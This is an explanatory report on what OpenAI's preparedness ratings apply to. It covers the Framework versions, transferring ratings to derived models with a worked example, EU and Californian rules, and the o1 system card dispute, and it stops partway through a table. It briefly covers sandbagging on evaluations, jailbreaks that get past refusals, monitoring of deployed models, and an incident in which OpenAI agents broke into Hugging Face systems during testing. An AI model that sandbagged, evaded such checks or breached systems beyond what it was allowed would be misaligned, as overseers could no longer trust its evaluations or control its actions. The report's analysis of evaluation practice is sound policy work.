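# What an OpenAI preparedness rating applies to: checkpoints, model variants, tools and routed systems

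## What OpenAI's preparedness ratings are and what they are given to

OpenAI tests its AI models for capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. Its policy for this testing, the Preparedness Framework, mainly sets out capability thresholds and the safeguards required when a model crosses one. A preparedness rating is OpenAI's finding on a model's capability level in one category of risk, such as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI publishes these ratings in system cards, its reports on the safety testing behind a release.

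OpenAI runs the tests behind a preparedness rating on one particular set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training), with particular settings and tools, but what it then releases often differs. The tests may have used an earlier checkpoint, meaning a version of the weights saved partway through training. The product may have a web browser that the tests lacked, or may consist of several models. This report calls whatever the evaluations ran on the tested model, whatever OpenAI applies the rating to the covered product, and the step from one to the other a transfer. Whether a transfer is sound depends on the details of each release and on what OpenAI is supposed to rate under the Framework, which is less clear than one would expect.

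OpenAI has published the Framework twice, as a beta in December 2023 and as version 2 in April 2025. System cards from before April 2025 use the beta's levels, so readers still need the beta to interpret them.

### The beta of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) has four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes self-copying and automated AI research. Each has four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a Low model helps attackers only with basic tasks such as translation. A Medium model makes skilled operators much faster at key tasks, for example by more than halving the time they need. At High, a model with tools can develop valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help, or can carry out a whole operation when given a detailed strategy.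 At Critical, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects, or can plan and run a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI called these levels speculative and expected to refine them.

Under the beta, each model gets two scores per category. The pre-mitigation score comes from testing versions without safety measures, including versions that OpenAI has fine-tuned (trained further) for the misuse in question, so that the test captures the "worst known case". The post-mitigation score comes from running the same evaluations on the model with its safeguards in place. If the pre-mitigation score is High or above, OpenAI has to protect the weights against theft. OpenAI may deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score is Medium or below, and may develop it further only if that score is High or below. In one of the beta's hypothetical scenarios, a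 newly trained model scores High in persuasion. OpenAI adds mitigations, tests again, finds Medium, has an outside auditor confirm the result and goes ahead.

So a level in a system card of that period means little unless the reader knows which of the two scores it is. OpenAI also noted in the beta that restricting a release to trusted parties could count as a mitigation. If so, the same weights could be rated High for the general public and Medium for a vetted group, and the score would describe the access arrangement as much as the model. But OpenAI's method was to rerun capability tests on the safeguarded model, and those tests don't measure who has access to it.

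In the beta, OpenAI also undertook to run pre-mitigation evaluations as often as needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. This would include "whenever there is a >2x effective compute ...". Effective compute is a forecaster's term for the computation used in training, adjusted upward for more efficient algorithms. The beta doesn't define the term or give a baseline for measuring the doubling, which is only one instance of the broader promise. If OpenAI gave a finished model a small amount of extra training for coding, the compute would come nowhere near doubling, so the compute threshold alone would not require new tests, but the promise about non-trivial changes might. The rule appears in the passage on pre-mitigation scores, and the passage on post-mitigation scores has no trigger for retesting.

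### Version 2 of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the four levels to two thresholds, High and Critical. Three categories remain as Tracked Categories, in which OpenAI measures every covered release: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a capability must create a risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nuclear and radiological threats, long-range autonomy, and sandbagging (a model doing worse on tests than it could) became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without rating models in them. The Framework dropped persuasion, for reasons that thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* called "entirely unpersuasive".

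In condensed form, the thresholds in version 2 are these:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can be connected to equipment and complete the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention |
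| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | A tool-augmented model finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened critical systems, or the model devises and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | The model's impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024 | The model can fully automate AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by sustained progress at five times the speed of 2024 |

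A High rating requires adequate safeguards before release and security controls during development. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

OpenAI said it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. The beta framework's central rule was "Medium or below", but that rule depended only on the border between Medium and High, which remains as the High threshold. Readers can no longer tell from the ratings whether a model would have been Low or Medium, since both now come out as "not High".

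The larger change is that version 2 has no post-mitigation score. In the change log, OpenAI calls it a "flawed approach" to rerun capability evaluations on the safeguarded model. A model that refuses every question about pathogens will score badly on a pathogen test, even though someone with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusals) may still be able to use its capabilities. OpenAI now rates the capability and argues separately that the safeguards are good enough, for instance because refusals hold up against jailbreaks, monitoring catches abusers in time, or only trustworthy people have access. Safeguards therefore can't lower a High rating, but OpenAI can release a High model with sufficient safeguards, whereas the beta required it to wait until the model's score fell to Medium.

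Opinions differ on how much that second step binds OpenAI. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside assessment, credits version 2 with clearer thinking on how tests and mitigations fit together, but objects that the passages on safeguards set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems right about the text of version 2, which requires OpenAI to find that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk but never puts a number on "sufficiently".

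### From test scores to a published rating

Under version 2, when OpenAI is about to release a new frontier model, it first runs Scalable Evaluations, which are automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous capability. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The results go into a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from across the company.

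The Safety Advisory Group can find that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or it can ask for a deep dive, which might be testing by human experts, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. The scores inform this finding but do not settle it, because OpenAI allows for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the finding is High, a Safeguards Report follows. It covers how this deployment could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each path to harm, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or proposes other conditions.

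The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The beta had much the same chain of command, but it also had a Preparedness team below the group that ran the evaluations, kept a running scorecard and reported monthly. Version 2 assigns no duties to that team by name.

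For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each Tracked Category and its reasons for releasing, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. The scope of testing might show which weights and tools the tests used, and therefore what a rating covers, but version 2 does not require OpenAI to be that specific.

### What gets the rating

Version 2 uses several terms for the thing being rated, and OpenAI defines none of them. OpenAI first describes its evaluations as indicating whether "a covered system" has reached a threshold. In the next paragraph, the aim is to approximate what an adversary could extract from "the deployment candidate model". Later on the same page, an indicative threshold is a sign that "a deployment" may have reached a capability threshold. On the next page, "every covered model" undergoes the tests, and the Safety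 Advisory Group may conclude that "the model" lacks High capability.

Treating capabilities as properties of models and risks as properties of deployments resolves much of this ambiguity. This reading fits the division into a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, and it is probably what OpenAI intended. The choice of word hardly matters when a product consists of one model and a chat window.

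Only one of the six thresholds, Critical in cybersecurity, uses the phrase "tool-augmented model", and only in the first of its two alternatives; the second uses just "model". Critical in biology also has two alternatives, one of which mentions a model that "can be connected to tools and equipment". The other four thresholds refer to "the model" and don't mention tools. High in cybersecurity also referred to a tool-augmented model in the beta, but version 2 changed this to "the model". Taken literally, the new wording would require the weights alone to automate an attack from end to end. OpenAI cannot have meant that, because a language model by itself only produces text, and somebody has to give it a way to run commands. Every cybersecurity rating therefore implies some set of tools, but the definitions leave open which set.

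The rules on elicitation (getting a model to show what it can do) fill part of this gap. OpenAI says it tests with the highest-capability settings and the best available scaffolds. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs it in steps. OpenAI also tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses for safety reasons, which it says "may require a separate model variant". The tested model can therefore differ from the released one even when OpenAI follows its own rules. This difference is fairly harmless, because a variant that hardly ever refuses should do at least as well on a dangerous task as the released product. But the rating may understate what the product can do if the tests ran on an earlier checkpoint, or without a browser that the product has. OpenAI regards any one-time test of a frontier model as "a lower bound,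 rather than a ceiling", since harnesses keep improving after the test.

### Which releases the Framework covers

Section 3.2 of version 2 sets the testing scope. The Framework applies to "any new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not already address. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally, such as o1 or o3;
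- any agentic system, meaning one that acts over many steps with tools, that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally;
- any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if it makes the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable;
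- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) with unexpectedly significant increases in capability.

The general condition and the examples conflict in some cases. Once OpenAI has a Safeguards Report for High biological capability, a later model that also reaches High in biology and runs behind the same safeguards poses no unaddressed risk in that category. The general condition would let that model skip the process unless it might reach Critical or cross a threshold in another category, but the first example includes every externally deployed frontier model. The stricter reading is the natural one for a flagship. For lesser models, it is debatable which reading applies, because "frontier model" is not defined.

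Changes in deployment conditions are the most telling item on the list. OpenAI accepts that it may need a new assessment even when the weights are unchanged, because people can now do more with them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a rating is simply a property of the weights. Much also depends on the meaning of "reasonably applicable", which someone at OpenAI has to judge for each new feature.

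The rule for updates and distilled models seems circular. A model comes into scope only if its gain in capability is unexpected and significant, but OpenAI has to measure the model in some way to notice such a gain. Presumably a quick check comes before the full suite, though version 2 does not require one, and a footnote makes extra measures the exception for derivatives of models below High. The beta's trigger, a doubling of effective compute, is gone, and none of the twelve entries in the change log covers its removal. One plausible reason is that OpenAI was by then using reasoning methods to get new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", so a trigger tied to training compute would have missed them.

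If OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk before release from a model still in development, it will select "an appropriate checkpoint" to assess. When it is unclear whether the Framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. In practice, this means an internal advisory body decides most borderline cases, such as mini models, specialised variants and new tools added to old weights.

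### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. A month later OpenAI announced that it was tightening its safety practices generally, which Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, linked to the growing cyber capabilities of its most advanced systems. As part of this, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

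A dispute over who does the testing arose the same week. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denied this and said the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report is right, OpenAI would not have violated the wording of version 2, which gives the team no named role.

No successor to version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, seems to have appeared by the end of November 2026. On 1 September OpenAI gave a model its first Critical rating, for GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, and *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's September post, ties that rating to version 2. But OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the Framework before any of its models reached Critical. Under version 2, a Critical rating means halting further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI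 set out its safeguards for Astra in the September post, outside the Framework. At the end of that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward), and added that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". It is unclear whether that is the expected update or a separate document. If OpenAI does add the idea to the Preparedness Framework, training runs would also need their own assessments.

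OpenAI's *Safety* news page has entries from 7 October to 9 November 2026, including a revised Model Spec (OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave) and a new system card addendum, but no new Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, groups the company's safeguards by stage, from research to internal deployment to external deployment.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 before the Hugging Face incident, does not replace the Preparedness Framework, although it has its own risk tiers for cyber offense, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It is meant to show how OpenAI's practices line up with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. On its release, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation", so the scope in section 3.2 of version 2 of that framework appears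 to be unchanged.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, proposed that AI developers agree on shared capability thresholds. It called perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for them. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. It depends on the model's weights and the text it predicts, so a perplexity threshold would apply to the model alone, and the result would be the same whether or not the product built around the model had a browser.

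## When a rating can be carried from one model to another

A developer that has tested one model can sometimes give a related model the same rating without repeating every test, as OpenAI did with o1, whose rating came from an earlier checkpoint. Suppose a developer has tested model A and now wants to release model B, an updated version of A. The argument for carrying over a finding of "not High" goes like this:

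1. The developer tested A properly, and A fell below the threshold.
2. B differs from A only in ways the developer knows about.
3. Those differences add less capability than A's margin, meaning its distance below the threshold.
4. Therefore B is below the threshold too.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but they are hard to establish, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

### The evidence behind each premise

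A low score shows that A is weak only if the testers got A to do its best. The developer therefore has to report which checkpoint it tested, with what settings and tools, and how uncertain the score is. It also has to show that refusals did not lower the score and that A was not sandbagging. In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI plans to deal with sandbagging either by finding a test method that overcomes it or by using "a conservative upper bound" on the model's results. Using the upper bound would shrink A's margin.

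The tests are proxies, so a developer could also measure A's score correctly but be wrong about the score at which the danger starts. OpenAI's deep dives are the relevant evidence on that threshold.

To show that it knows how A and B differ, the developer needs a complete list of differences in weights, training data, computation per answer, tools, harness and safeguards. It should have these records, but outsiders have only the system card. Even a complete list doesn't show what the model learned from its training. For example, extra training on code could also make a model better at planning long tasks, which matters for cyberattacks.

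The claim about the size of the differences is the hardest to support. Running B through the same tests would check it directly, but would also make the transfer unnecessary. So the evidence tends to be indirect: a benchmark that takes less work to run, used on both models; the effect of similar updates on earlier models; or general knowledge of what a certain kind of change does. The developer has to make the comparison separately in each risk category, since an update might add nothing in biology and a lot in cybersecurity. Gains can also interact. A browser adds much more to a model that can plan than to one that can't, so adding up gains measured separately may understate their combined effect.

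The argument also assumes that the same test score indicates the same risk for both models. OpenAI's biological tests in version 2 cover how useful a model's information is and how well the model works with tools, for example to order precursor materials online. If a developer tested only the information, giving B a browser might barely change its score while making it much more useful to an attacker.

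### A worked example

In this invented example, the indicative threshold is 50%. Model A scores 42%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 48%, so the whole interval is below the threshold. An update then produces Model B, which scores 3 points higher. The best estimate for B, 45%, is still below the threshold, but the interval now runs from 39% to 51%, so its upper end is above the threshold.

If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the standard error is about 3.1 points (6 divided by 1.96). A's score is 8 points, or 2.6 standard errors, below the threshold, so there is about a 0.5% chance that its true score is above it. B's score is 5 points, or 1.6 standard errors, below the threshold, which raises that chance to about 5%. The 3-point update therefore makes a wrong "not High" rating roughly ten times as likely.

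This calculation assumes the gain is exactly 3 points. Suppose the developer instead estimated it from a few earlier updates as 3 points, give or take 4. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(6² + 4²), or about 7.2 points. B's interval becomes roughly 38% to 52%, and the chance of crossing rises to about 9%.

Under-elicitation would make things worse, because it biases the score downward. If a better harness would have raised A's score by 5 points, then A's real level was 47% and B's is 50%, which leaves no margin. The interval around the original score doesn't account for this error, because it covers only the noise in the test as the developer ran it.

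Small updates can also add up. Three updates of 3 percentage points each would take the model from 42% to 51%. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, it sees a minor change each time and doesn't notice that the last version has crossed the threshold. It has to compare each version with the last model it tested in full.

If there is a 5% chance that B is above 50%, the transfer argument isn't strong enough by itself. The natural response is to test B, because that chance alone doesn't make B a High model.

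### Why the direction of the error matters

A developer can accept more doubt when it carries over a High rating from A to B than when it carries over "not High". If it carries over High and B is in fact weaker, it adds safeguards that B doesn't need. B may then refuse biologists' legitimate questions, and the release may cost more and come later. If it carries over "not High" and B is in fact High, it may release B without the safeguards that High requires, even though B can help a novice make a biological weapon.

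Suppose, as an invented figure, that the second mistake is 100 times as bad as the first. It is then better to treat B as High whenever the probability that it is High exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. In the example, that probability is 5%, well above the threshold. People will disagree about the ratio, but at 5%, releasing B as "not High" is the better choice only if the ratio is below 19 to 1.

Developers already reason this way about some new models. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says, as an example of a safety margin, that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. It adds that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that passing them does not prove the model has it. A High rating may therefore mean only that OpenAI could not rule out the capability, and the same uncertainty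 remains when the rating is carried to a sibling model.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, goes further in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary developer that does not necessarily reflect METR's own view of a good policy. The draft notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all took a precautionary approach to biological risk. The imaginary developer then presumes that any model with similar scores on proxy benchmarks reaches the same risk tier, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, suggests otherwise. It thus applies a precautionary finding about one company's model to another company's model on the basis of test scores. This seems defensible because a mistake would mostly lead to unneeded safeguards. Presuming that a model is safe because a competitor's model with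 similar scores was safe would be much harder to defend.

A High rating means that the model has reached High but not Critical. If B is more capable than A, carrying A's High rating over to B is cautious about the first finding but risky about the second, because B may have reached Critical. A High rating can therefore be carried more safely to a sibling of equal or lower capability than to a more capable successor.

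### Footnote 6 of version 2

OpenAI's rule for derived models is in a footnote to the testing scope of version 2. If OpenAI found that a model does not cross a High threshold, models it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from that model ordinarily need no additional safety measures, "barring reason to believe a significant increase in capability has occurred". (Quantising means storing the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run.)

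The default is reasonable for quantising, since a quantised model approximates the original and normally performs the same or slightly worse. Distillation is less clear. The smaller model usually ends up weaker than its teacher, but it may have had other training too, and because it costs less to run, a user can make more attempts at a task for the same money. The default is hardest to justify for fine-tuning, which can mean anything from a slight change of tone to a long run of reinforcement learning. Even a small amount of training isn't very reassuring, since reasoning methods can produce new capabilities with less training than before. Elsewhere in version 2, OpenAI says its own testers should fine-tune a model whose weights it plans to release, to approximate what attackers could get out of it. It is odd that OpenAI also treats fine-tuning as ordinarily harmless.

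The bigger problem is the burden of proof. Footnote 6 requires a developer to do more only if there is a reason to suspect a gain, whereas the transfer argument needs evidence that the gain is smaller than the margin. If nobody measures B, there may be no reason to suspect a gain, and then the exception doesn't apply. The developer in the worked example had an estimate of 3 points, but footnote 6 would not require one.

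"Significant" is also not defined in terms of how far the parent model scored below the threshold. A 9-point gain doesn't matter if the parent scored 10%, but it takes the new model over the threshold if the parent scored 42%. A rule that compared the gain with the parent's distance from the threshold would be no harder to state.

The meaning of "safety measures" is also unclear. If it means only safeguards, the footnote is close to trivial, because a model below High doesn't need the safeguards for High. Since the footnote is attached to the list of releases that need testing, the term probably covers tests as well. The wording also leaves open whether OpenAI must have tested the parent itself. If B gets its status through footnote 6, and OpenAI then fine-tunes C from B, the wording doesn't clearly stop C from inheriting the finding too, so three 3-point updates could pass unnoticed.

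Footnote 6 has no rule for a model B derived from a model A that did reach High. Given the asymmetry, the sensible default would be to treat B as High until tests show otherwise. OpenAI may not need a new finding where A's Safeguards Report already covers the risk, and it expects to reuse many safeguards from one deployment to the next. A's report can cover B as long as B runs behind the same safeguards. If outsiders can download B and run it themselves, most of those safeguards no longer apply.

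OpenAI releases many variants, and running the full suite on every quantised copy would take a lot of effort for little information. Its rule avoids that work, and the word "ordinarily" leaves room for judgment. A narrower rule that kept the default for quantising and required a short test after fine-tuning could have both advantages.

### The European and Californian rules

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to comply with part of the European Union's AI Act. It applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. An appendix to its *Safety & Security Chapter* lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model on a particular risk.

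A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

- it has completed a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report, or it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025;
- the developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes when the developer built the model itself;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

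The new model then has to meet three more:

- the developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise;
- the new model's scores on light benchmarks, for both general and risk-specific capabilities, are all equal to or below those of the reference model, apart from negligible error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk;
- no known difference in capabilities, behavioural tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

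The developer must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty. The Code is much stricter than footnote 6 because the developer has to run benchmarks on B and cannot rely on an absence of suspicion. It also compares B directly with A, whereas footnote 6 starts from a parent below a threshold. In the worked example, B's 45% is above A's 42%, so B fails unless the developer can show that the 3 points make no material difference, regardless of A's 8-point margin.

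The European Commission also gives a developer six months to find another reference model, or to do the work it skipped, if the original finding turns out to be wrong and the reference model loses its status. It also seems harder to build a chain of small updates in which each model relies on the one before, because a model that skipped parts of the assessment has arguably not completed the full process and so could not become a reference model. Older models, however, can qualify by date without a full assessment. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code named OpenAI's o3 among the most advanced models on the EU market when the Code came out, so o3 could qualify this way if it met the other two conditions.

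If a model counts as "similarly safe", its developer does not need independent evaluators before release, and does not have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards or publish a summary of its report. The developer must still justify the claim to the AI Office, but the public may learn least about a model's testing when the developer relied on another model's results.

The glossary defines a model more carefully than version 2 does. It says that one model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, and that comparing models means comparing single versions. A version with a browser therefore needs its own comparison. Separate guidelines from the Commission, which METR quotes in the November 2025 revision of its sample policy, treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. Under these guidelines, an ordinary fine-tuned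 update is not a new model, and what matters is whether the old assessment still holds.

The European Commission's Code requires a developer to update its report when something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, such as further post-training (training after the main run), access to more tools, or more computation when the model is used. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. The safety margin must take account of later gains in capability, under-elicitation and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. That track record would be especially useful for carrying over a rating, since a developer could check how often its past estimates of "3 points" were right. The Code gives no figure for the margin. METR's sample policy is more specific about when to reassess, with an imaginary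 developer that runs light tests whenever effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training and before giving the model new tools.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm ZwillGen, is mainly a disclosure law. AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and all later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A fine-tuned descendant of a frontier model is therefore still a frontier model, however little additional training it received. A small distilled model might not be one, because its own training may fall far below the threshold and it isn't obvious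 that learning from a larger model's outputs counts as modifying that model.

The California law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to describe in a published framework how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. Whether model B in the example needs a report would therefore depend largely on the developer's own rule.

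A large developer's report, which can be a system card, has to summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It doesn't have to identify the exact version tested, so a developer could comply and still leave readers unsure whether the results came from A or B. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer might therefore break the law by presenting A's results as B's, but probably not by openly arguing that A's results also apply to B, even if that argument turned out to be mistaken.

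### Which models OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers frontier models as defined by the Californian law and general-purpose models with systemic risk as defined by the EU's AI Act. Its procedures apply to covered models that OpenAI deploys externally and, in some cases, to internal ones where the danger is that a model gets around oversight.

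Coverage therefore depends heavily on training compute, but OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework does not rely on legal compute thresholds. A small distilled model with an unexpected gain in cyber capability could fall under the Preparedness Framework but outside the Frontier Governance Framework. The law could also cover a large model whose capabilities are nowhere near High.

The definitions of harm also differ. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in version 2. But the capability tiers are nearly the same. Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons repeats the High threshold of version 2 almost word for word, and Tier 3 repeats Critical. The cyber tiers are similarly close. A rating wrongly carried from one model to another under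 one framework would therefore probably be wrong under the other.

SB 53 requires OpenAI to explain how it decides whether a model has been "substantially modified", but the document does not use that phrase. In the closest passage, OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risk has changed. It commits more firmly to updating a model's report, but only for models subject to the EU's AI Act.

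Even there, OpenAI's wording is narrower than the Code's. Its examples of changes that could undermine an assessment include further post-training and riskier integration into its own systems, but leave out additional tools and more computation during use. The Code also lets a developer skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (including the tools it can use) have not changed. OpenAI's version requires only that the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". Adding a browser without changing the weights changes the model's affordances, but whether it changes the capabilities depends on whether the term refers to the weights or the product.

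## o1: a rating based on an earlier checkpoint

OpenAI released o1 in ChatGPT on 5 December 2024. It is a reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a long written chain of thought before answering. It replaced o1-preview, which had come out in September with a smaller model, o1-mini. In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) reported that the Safety Advisory Group had rated o1 Medium overall under the beta Preparedness Framework. The model was rated Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and Low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. o1-preview and o1-mini had the same ratings.

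The group directly classified only the pre-mitigation version of o1, a research model that OpenAI had post-trained differently and did not release. It then gave the post-mitigation version the same levels "to err on the side of caution". This seems safe, since one would expect safety training to lower a model's scores on dangerous tasks, if it changes them at all.

The post-mitigation version that OpenAI tested also differed from the model it released. On page 15 of the original PDF, OpenAI described the tested o1 as a "near-final, post-mitigation model", but did not explain how it differed from the o1 in ChatGPT. Earlier in the card, OpenAI warned only that exact scores for the production model "may vary slightly".

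### Lower scores than o1-preview

For the cybersecurity rating, OpenAI used more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing, and could use them for up to 60 rounds per attempt. With 12 attempts at each challenge, the models solved these shares:

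| Level of challenge | o1 (near-final) | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 46% | 50% |
| Collegiate | 13% | 25% |
| Professional | 13% | 16% |

OpenAI does not use the high-school challenges for risk ratings, so only the lower two rows matter here. If the three levels had about the same number of challenges, a gap of 3 points is roughly one challenge and a gap of 12 points is roughly four. Chance could explain much of the difference, but OpenAI attributed it largely to "better instruction-following of o1-preview".

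o1 also failed to beat its predecessor on tests of software and machine-learning work, which OpenAI used for the autonomy rating. In MLE-bench, an agent gets a graphics processor and 24 hours to compete in each of 75 past machine-learning contests. With ten attempts, o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 37% of them, against 24% for o1. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model has to fix without seeing the tests its fix must pass, o1-preview scored 41.3% and o1 40.9%.

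### The dispute over the card

Some readers concluded that OpenAI had made o1 worse than the preview. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* reproduces the exchange that followed. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon explained that the preparedness tests had used an earlier checkpoint "that does not follow instructions as well". He wrote that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way" and that he wasn't sure why the company had not communicated this better.

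Someone asked why OpenAI didn't rerun the tests and revise the card. Roon answered that progress was so fast that OpenAI had to write more of these cards, and that preparedness tests are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off what it can do. That purpose makes testing an earlier checkpoint a bigger problem, because the test result can certify the released model only if that model is unlikely to score much higher.

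thezvi had three complaints: OpenAI had communicated badly, had not tested the model it released, and had done a poor job of eliciting what the tested model could do. He had sent OpenAI a draft on 11 December and had no substantive reply two days later. He would not have been surprised to learn that o1 belonged in Medium in more categories, though he would have been surprised by High. What worried him more was that the same combination of mistakes could one day lead OpenAI to rate a High model as Medium. He made the same complaint about o1 pro, a mode that spends more computation on each answer.

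Parts of this were wrong. He implied that OpenAI had not had time to say in the card that the results were out of date, but the sentence about the near-final model was already in the PDF of 5 December. It was easy to miss because OpenAI called the tested model simply "o1" in the results. He also called the cybersecurity result obsolete and said it "tells us nothing", which is too strong, because a score from an earlier version with the same base model gives at least a rough floor for the later one.

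He also wrongly presumed that METR had used the final model when it tested o1 on long computer tasks, with results he found "rather scary". OpenAI said in the same PDF that METR had evaluated "an earlier checkpoint of o1", and a METR researcher confirmed in a reply to him that the group had tested neither the released o1 nor o1 pro.

This correction helps his case on elicitation, because it means an unfinished o1 could already do considerably more than initial testing suggested. With a simple harness, METR's checkpoint seemed to do worse than a publicly available model. After METR adapted the harness, partly by having the model choose among six options at each step, the same checkpoint performed about as well as people given two hours per task. METR judged that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because the model used its tools incorrectly.

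The METR researcher cautioned that "spurious" was a broad label and that, in experiments with earlier models, about half of such failures had been fixable with a small amount of effort. The researcher also explained why it is hard to prove a model safe with tests like these. If a prompt gets a model to complete a task, that is strong evidence that the model can do it, but nobody can try every prompt that users will try after release. To get a reasonable upper bound on a model's abilities, testers need some advantage over those users, such as a model without refusal training or permission to fine-tune the model a little. Testers of OpenAI's pre-mitigation model had the first advantage, which helps if a model refuses to hack but helps less if it is willing to hack and gets the tool format wrong.

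### The new model and the amended card

On 17 December OpenAI made a new version of o1, o1-2024-12-17, available to outside developers. In *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers*, OpenAI (2024) called it "a new post-trained version" of the model in ChatGPT and said that ChatGPT would soon switch to it too.

Two days later OpenAI added a section called "Scope of testing" to the system card. In this amended card, OpenAI (2024) named the checkpoints and explained which tests had used which:

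| Version of o1 | Tests in the amended card |
|---|---|
| o1-near-final-checkpoint | Preparedness tests and external red teaming (outside experts looking for dangerous behaviour) |
| o1-dec5-release | Refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations and bias; safety of the chain of thought; performance in other languages |
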